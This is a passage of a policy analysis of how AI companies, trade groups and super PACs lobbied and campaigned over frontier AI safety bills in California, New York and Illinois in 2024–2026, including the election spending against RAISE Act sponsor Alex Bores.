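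Opponents of the RAISE Act reached Hochul personally. The San Francisco Public Press, relying on the New York Times, reported that she raised money in San Francisco with help from the investor Ron Conway, a backer of Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC. It also reported that both groups had lobbied against the bill. But the bill's supporters raised money for Hochul too, so any influence from donations would have run in both directions. In October Bores co-hosted a dinner in Manhattan, attended by AI experts and engineers, that raised nearly $250,000 for her re-election.

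Of 79 letters that legislators received as the stronger bill advanced, 73 supported it, and 84% of New Yorkers supported it in polls. Hochul still replaced it, so she was probably not responding to a general lack of support. The main remaining explanations are private lobbying, her own caution and the appeal of matching California. Any or all of these could have played a part, and the public record doesn't show which did.

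### What lobbying expenditure can show

The best figure from official filings is the $200,000 that Anthropic spent on lobbying over SB 53, according to California records that the San Francisco Public Press examined. Anthropic also hired the Sacramento firm Niemela Pappas & Associates. Yet the September amendments weakened the bill on all three points where Anthropic said it wanted a stronger law. Anthropic may have won other points in private, but the spending figure does not show which.

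Figures for other companies are less useful. OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento in spring 2024, according to KQED, while SB 1047 was advancing. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying money on bills such as the RAISE Act. In a campaign aimed at the public, the American Innovators Network spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements, according to press reports, and sent New Yorkers text messages warning that the RAISE Act would destroy jobs.

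Industry Insider's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* referred to a "massive outpouring" of lobbying money late in California's 2025 session and named Meta and OpenAI among the most vocal opponents of SB 53. It gave no lobbying total, and neither company was on the committee's list of opponents. The article is weak evidence that the two companies lobbied hard in private, though they may have.

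Even complete spending figures would not show whether lobbying changed a bill. They do not include what the lobbyists asked for, and a company may spend the most when it is losing. It may also pay lobbyists to support a bill, as Anthropic eventually did. Spending would be stronger evidence of influence if a filing named the amendment a company wanted and the bill's author then made that amendment although no one else had asked for it.

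The number of opponents is also a poor guide to how much lobbying changed the bills. SB 1047 had 165 registered opponents, and Pluribus News reported that they outnumbered supporters by more than three to one. The bill still passed both houses with a release ban, yearly audits and new liability. SB 53 had only nine registered opponents and more than 50 supporters, yet Wiener deleted its audits and cut its fines by 90%. Opponents got more from the legislature when fewer of them registered, probably because Wiener had learned from SB 1047 that passing both houses was not enough for a bill to become law.

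### Governors, legislators and sponsors

Newsom had more power over SB 53 than any company, because he could veto it as he had vetoed SB 1047. In late August 2025, Wiener was negotiating with technology companies while trying to persuade the governor, Bloomberg Government reported. The governor's office took part in the talks that produced the September amendments. When Newsom signed the law, Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation", according to KQED.

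Some concessions that look like victories for companies may have been Newsom's own conditions, though he may have adopted them after hearing from companies. The public record does not show which changes came from him.

Wiener could also have conceded points before anyone asked. Even the July version of SB 53 contained no new liability for harms, so companies did not have to lobby against it in 2025. Their campaign against SB 1047 had already shown that including it would provoke opposition. Lobbying against one bill can shape a later one without any record of a request, a meeting or a payment.

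Legislators sometimes made the bills stricter. In June 2024 the privacy committee amended SB 1047 to require audits and remove an exemption for some models, changes it described as strengthening the bill. New York's legislators turned Hochul's near-copy of SB 53 into a somewhat stricter law. But companies seem to have won more often in California in 2025. CalMatters (2025) found that the state's new laws on chatbots, data centres and algorithmic pricing had also been weakened before they passed, which suggests that SB 53 was part of a wider pattern and that frontier developers were not unusually powerful.

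The advocacy groups that sponsored SB 53, Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, accepted much of the narrowing and still backed the final bill. Gandhi defended the limits on whistleblower protection as a balance between protecting the public and protecting trade secrets. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project saw the disclosure rules as "evidence-generating policy" that would produce the information needed to write better-targeted laws later. For a sponsor with that aim, getting companies to publish at all mattered more than keeping the fines or audits.

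Other supporters were less satisfied. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, told the San Francisco Public Press that the narrower protection was "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of the privacy group Oakland Privacy said that if SB 53 were the only AI safety law California ever passed, it would be "nowhere near good enough". Both groups had backed an earlier draft with broader protection, and the committee still listed them as supporters in September.

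## Did opposition fade, or did it move to trade groups, elections and other bills?

OpenAI's opposition faded, but Andreessen Horowitz's moved, as the firm kept fighting state AI laws and put much of its money into elections. Meta's case is less clear, because it praised SB 53 a month after starting its own political committee in California. The trade groups that fought SB 53 are weak evidence that opposition moved to them, since most had also fought SB 1047.

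### Trade groups and their members

In September 2025, nine business groups still objected to SB 53, but no frontier developer did so in its own name. Some of these groups had frontier developers as members. Gizmodo reported that the members of the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress, which both opposed the bill, included Google and Meta, as well as Amazon, but it did not specify which company belonged to which group. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all belonged to TechNet in 2024, but it is unclear whether they were still members when it took its "oppose unless amended" position on SB 53.

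Companies join these groups partly to stop legislation. *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (Axios, 2024) reported that the model developer Cohere had joined TechNet, and explained that growing companies want such groups "to fight off any bills they don't want". Google and Meta could therefore benefit from a campaign against SB 53 without opposing the bill under their own names.

As in 2024, a trade group's position did not reliably show what its members thought. Anthropic, a TechNet member, endorsed SB 53 while TechNet was still demanding changes. Many members also have quite different interests. TechNet announced Anthropic's membership alongside those of Block, a payments company, and Rover, a pet-care marketplace. Rover would not have had to publish a frontier AI framework, but it might have worried about what California would regulate next.

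Trade groups continued their campaign in 2025 with less force than in 2024, and the large developers had stopped openly joining in. The California Chamber of Commerce had called SB 1047 beyond repair, but it asked for amendments to SB 53. If the developers had simply handed their opposition to the trade groups, the groups should have fought harder in 2025.

### The super PACs of August 2025

Opposition through elections was newer. Two super PACs with an interest in AI started in August 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, as long as they do not coordinate their spending with candidates.

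The larger one, Leading the Future, copied the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) described the model as building a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who want unwelcome regulation, and giving money to friendly candidates in both parties. In 2024, Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, according to Fortune (2025). Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, was also a spokesman for Fairshake.

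Leading the Future says it wants a single national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". It has separate committees for Democrats and Republicans, and a non-profit arm, Build American AI, which can run issue ads without naming its donors. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cited the group's claim that the network raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. The main committee's official filing showed $50.3 million. Its largest donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together, and Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each that year.

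Meta started the other committee, Meta California. Transformer described both committees' mission as discouraging AI regulation "at all costs", which is a critic's summary and not their stated aim. Because Meta California is the company's own committee, it is better evidence of Meta's intentions than Brockman's personal gift is of OpenAI's. It also makes Meta's praise for SB 53 weaker evidence that its opposition had faded, because the company had just prepared to spend money on state politics. Meta could have found SB 53 acceptable and still wanted to be ready for a stricter bill.

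Both committees started before Wiener narrowed SB 53 on 5 September, so they were not a response to the final text.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target. In November 2025, while Hochul was still deciding what to do with his bill, the group began opposing him in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that the group spent more than $8 million against him and interprets the spending as a warning to other politicians.

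The group's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at the data company Palantir and for accepting donations from its employees. That was probably more promising than attacking him over the RAISE Act, which most New Yorkers supported in polls.

As of late June 2026, Bores was the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed. It had not opposed Wiener, even though he had written both California bills and was also running for Congress.

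Bores lost the primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, by about 35% to 39% with most votes counted. It is hard to credit Leading the Future with the result, because Lasher had been the favourite from the start, with endorsements from Hochul and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. The former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent at least $10 million supporting Lasher, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Groups that favour AI safety rules spent over $19 million supporting Bores, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him.

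The attacks may have helped Bores by making him nationally known. His chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote. Lasher also rejected the role of industry candidate, telling supporters that he would not be "taking my cues" from either of the big AI companies that had shown an interest in the race.

If the campaign was meant to frighten other politicians, the November elections gave them some reason to be less afraid. Wiener won a seat in the House of Representatives, as did Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Both had help from Public First, a network that supports stricter rules, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 of them won, but many of the winners had safe seats. Sledge found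 in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Backing a winning candidate did not guarantee that Leading the Future would get the policies it wanted. The group spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida, but he then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed.

### Company money and personal money

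OpenAI has tried to distance itself from its president's donation. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published by the company on 1 June, said that OpenAI had given nothing to any super PAC or candidate and that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity. It added that OpenAI did not direct Leading the Future's activities or "have visibility into their operations".

OpenAI and Leading the Future were less separate when the group began. OpenAI acknowledges that Lehane was consulted on setting it up, but says he has no current involvement. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* also reported text messages in which Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, named OpenAI as one of his four funders and wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had given money.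 Leamer was in a position to know, but he may have meant the Brockmans when he wrote "OpenAI". His messages don't establish that the company paid. Lehane's advice is firmer evidence of a connection, and it means that OpenAI's chief lobbyist was helping the group in the same year that he asked Newsom for a national model.

Some OpenAI employees disagreed with Greg Brockman, the company's president, and in July 2026 a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had already told staff in June that he felt terrible about the "distraction" and had no plans to give more. Leading the Future had been expecting another $25 million from Brockman and his wife.

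Andreessen Horowitz's position is clearer because the firm and its founders have taken the same side. By June 2026, Andreessen and Horowitz had each given Leading the Future $25 million. The firm also backs the American Innovators Network, which opposed the RAISE Act and SB 315, the Illinois audit bill.

Anthropic and Amodei funded the other side. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, and Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First's network, on condition that none of it went towards elections. Much of the press treated Public First's election spending as Anthropic's despite this condition, though a restricted gift can still help campaigns indirectly by paying for other work and freeing up unrestricted money. Public First's network accounted for more than $13 million of the spending for Bores. It also transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener,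 according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which relayed figures from TechCrunch.

| | Reported backers | Aim | Midterm spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading the Future** | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; the Brockmans | A single, light national framework | At least $54 million |
| **Public First** | Amodei and other AI safety advocates; Anthropic funds a related non-profit | Stricter regulation | More than $63 million, by its own count |
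| **Guardrails Alliance** | OpenAI employees, among others | Defeat candidates the AI industry supports | More than $1 million |

The industry was split, and both sides had money from people at AI companies. In 2024 Anthropic had disagreed with the other developers mainly in letters about one bill, but by 2026 they also disagreed about who should sit in Congress.

### Other state AI bills

A company can accept a light frontier safety law and still resist other AI regulation. OpenAI's conduct in Illinois is the best-documented example. Transformer reported that in spring 2026 the company supported a bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, but that after employees complained, it dropped the bill and endorsed SB 315 instead. OpenAI had not given liability as a reason for its friendlier response to SB 53, but its support for the Illinois shield suggests that liability mattered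 to it. Endorsing SB 315 required little concession on that point, because the bill's amended text created no civil liability.

Musk's support for SB 1047 did not mean that xAI would accept every state AI law either, as its lawsuit over Colorado's showed.

The evidence from California is thinner. AB 1018, a 2025 bill on automated decisions about people, would be a useful comparison with SB 53, but it is unclear whether any frontier developer fought it. Business groups did oppose related bills that year. LA Chamber's *Legislation Tracker* (2025) records that the chamber joined coalition letters led by the California Chamber of Commerce against two workplace surveillance bills. AB 1221 would have made employers give workers 30 days' notice of a new surveillance tool, and AB 1331 would have banned monitoring in off-duty areas. Both had stalled by mid-September.

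Those bills affected almost any large employer, so a chamber of commerce's opposition to them is weak evidence of what OpenAI or Google thought. Their broad reach does help explain why the trade groups kept opposing AI bills when the developers went quiet. SB 53 covered a handful of companies, while most of the groups' members had more to fear from rules on hiring and monitoring staff.

In September 2026 OpenAI hired three people to work on state policy, with experience in both parties, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). The hires show that OpenAI is preparing for more state bills, but not which ones it will support. That same month it backed several California AI bills, so by then its support extended beyond disclosure laws.

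### Is the complaint about conflicting laws sincere?

OpenAI and Anthropic say they favour light rules for the largest developers, preferably from Congress, and object to states making conflicting ones. Their actions since December 2025 mostly fit this position. Both welcomed New York's near-copy of SB 53, and both testified for the Illinois bill even though it added audits. A company that wanted as few state laws as possible would have had little reason to help a third state pass one.

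OpenAI's earlier record fits less well with a desire for consistent state laws. In September 2025 the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage called it "very disingenuous" for the company to present itself as eager for federal leadership when it had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. He suspected that it really wanted to "make the number of bills go down", Transformer reported. OpenAI answered part of this criticism in July 2026, when Lehane listed the rules he wanted states to share. But its support for the liability shield that spring had little to do with consistency, since a shield in Illinois alone would have made state laws less alike.

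Leading the Future has changed its position too. In 2025 it and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption. By June 2026 Leading the Future had endorsed the RAISE Act, after spending millions against its sponsor, and Build American AI had endorsed SB 315 after it passed. Both groups shifted after OpenAI did. This may mean that Leading the Future could accept matching state laws, or only that it was responding to a major donor whose employees were angry. Around the same time, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors had run anonymous accounts on X, so its public endorsements don't show all of its campaigning.

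Andreessen Horowitz also complains about a patchwork of laws, but it objects to states regulating AI development at all. Matching laws would make compliance easier for the companies it funds, but states would still be regulating AI development, so the firm remained opposed after the changes that satisfied OpenAI.

Meta has been less explicit. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* includes Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The list also covers Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, a proposal to let AI companies seek waivers from federal rules. Meta could support Cruz's plan and still accept SB 53, but its support suggests that it wanted lighter federal regulation as well as consistency between the states.
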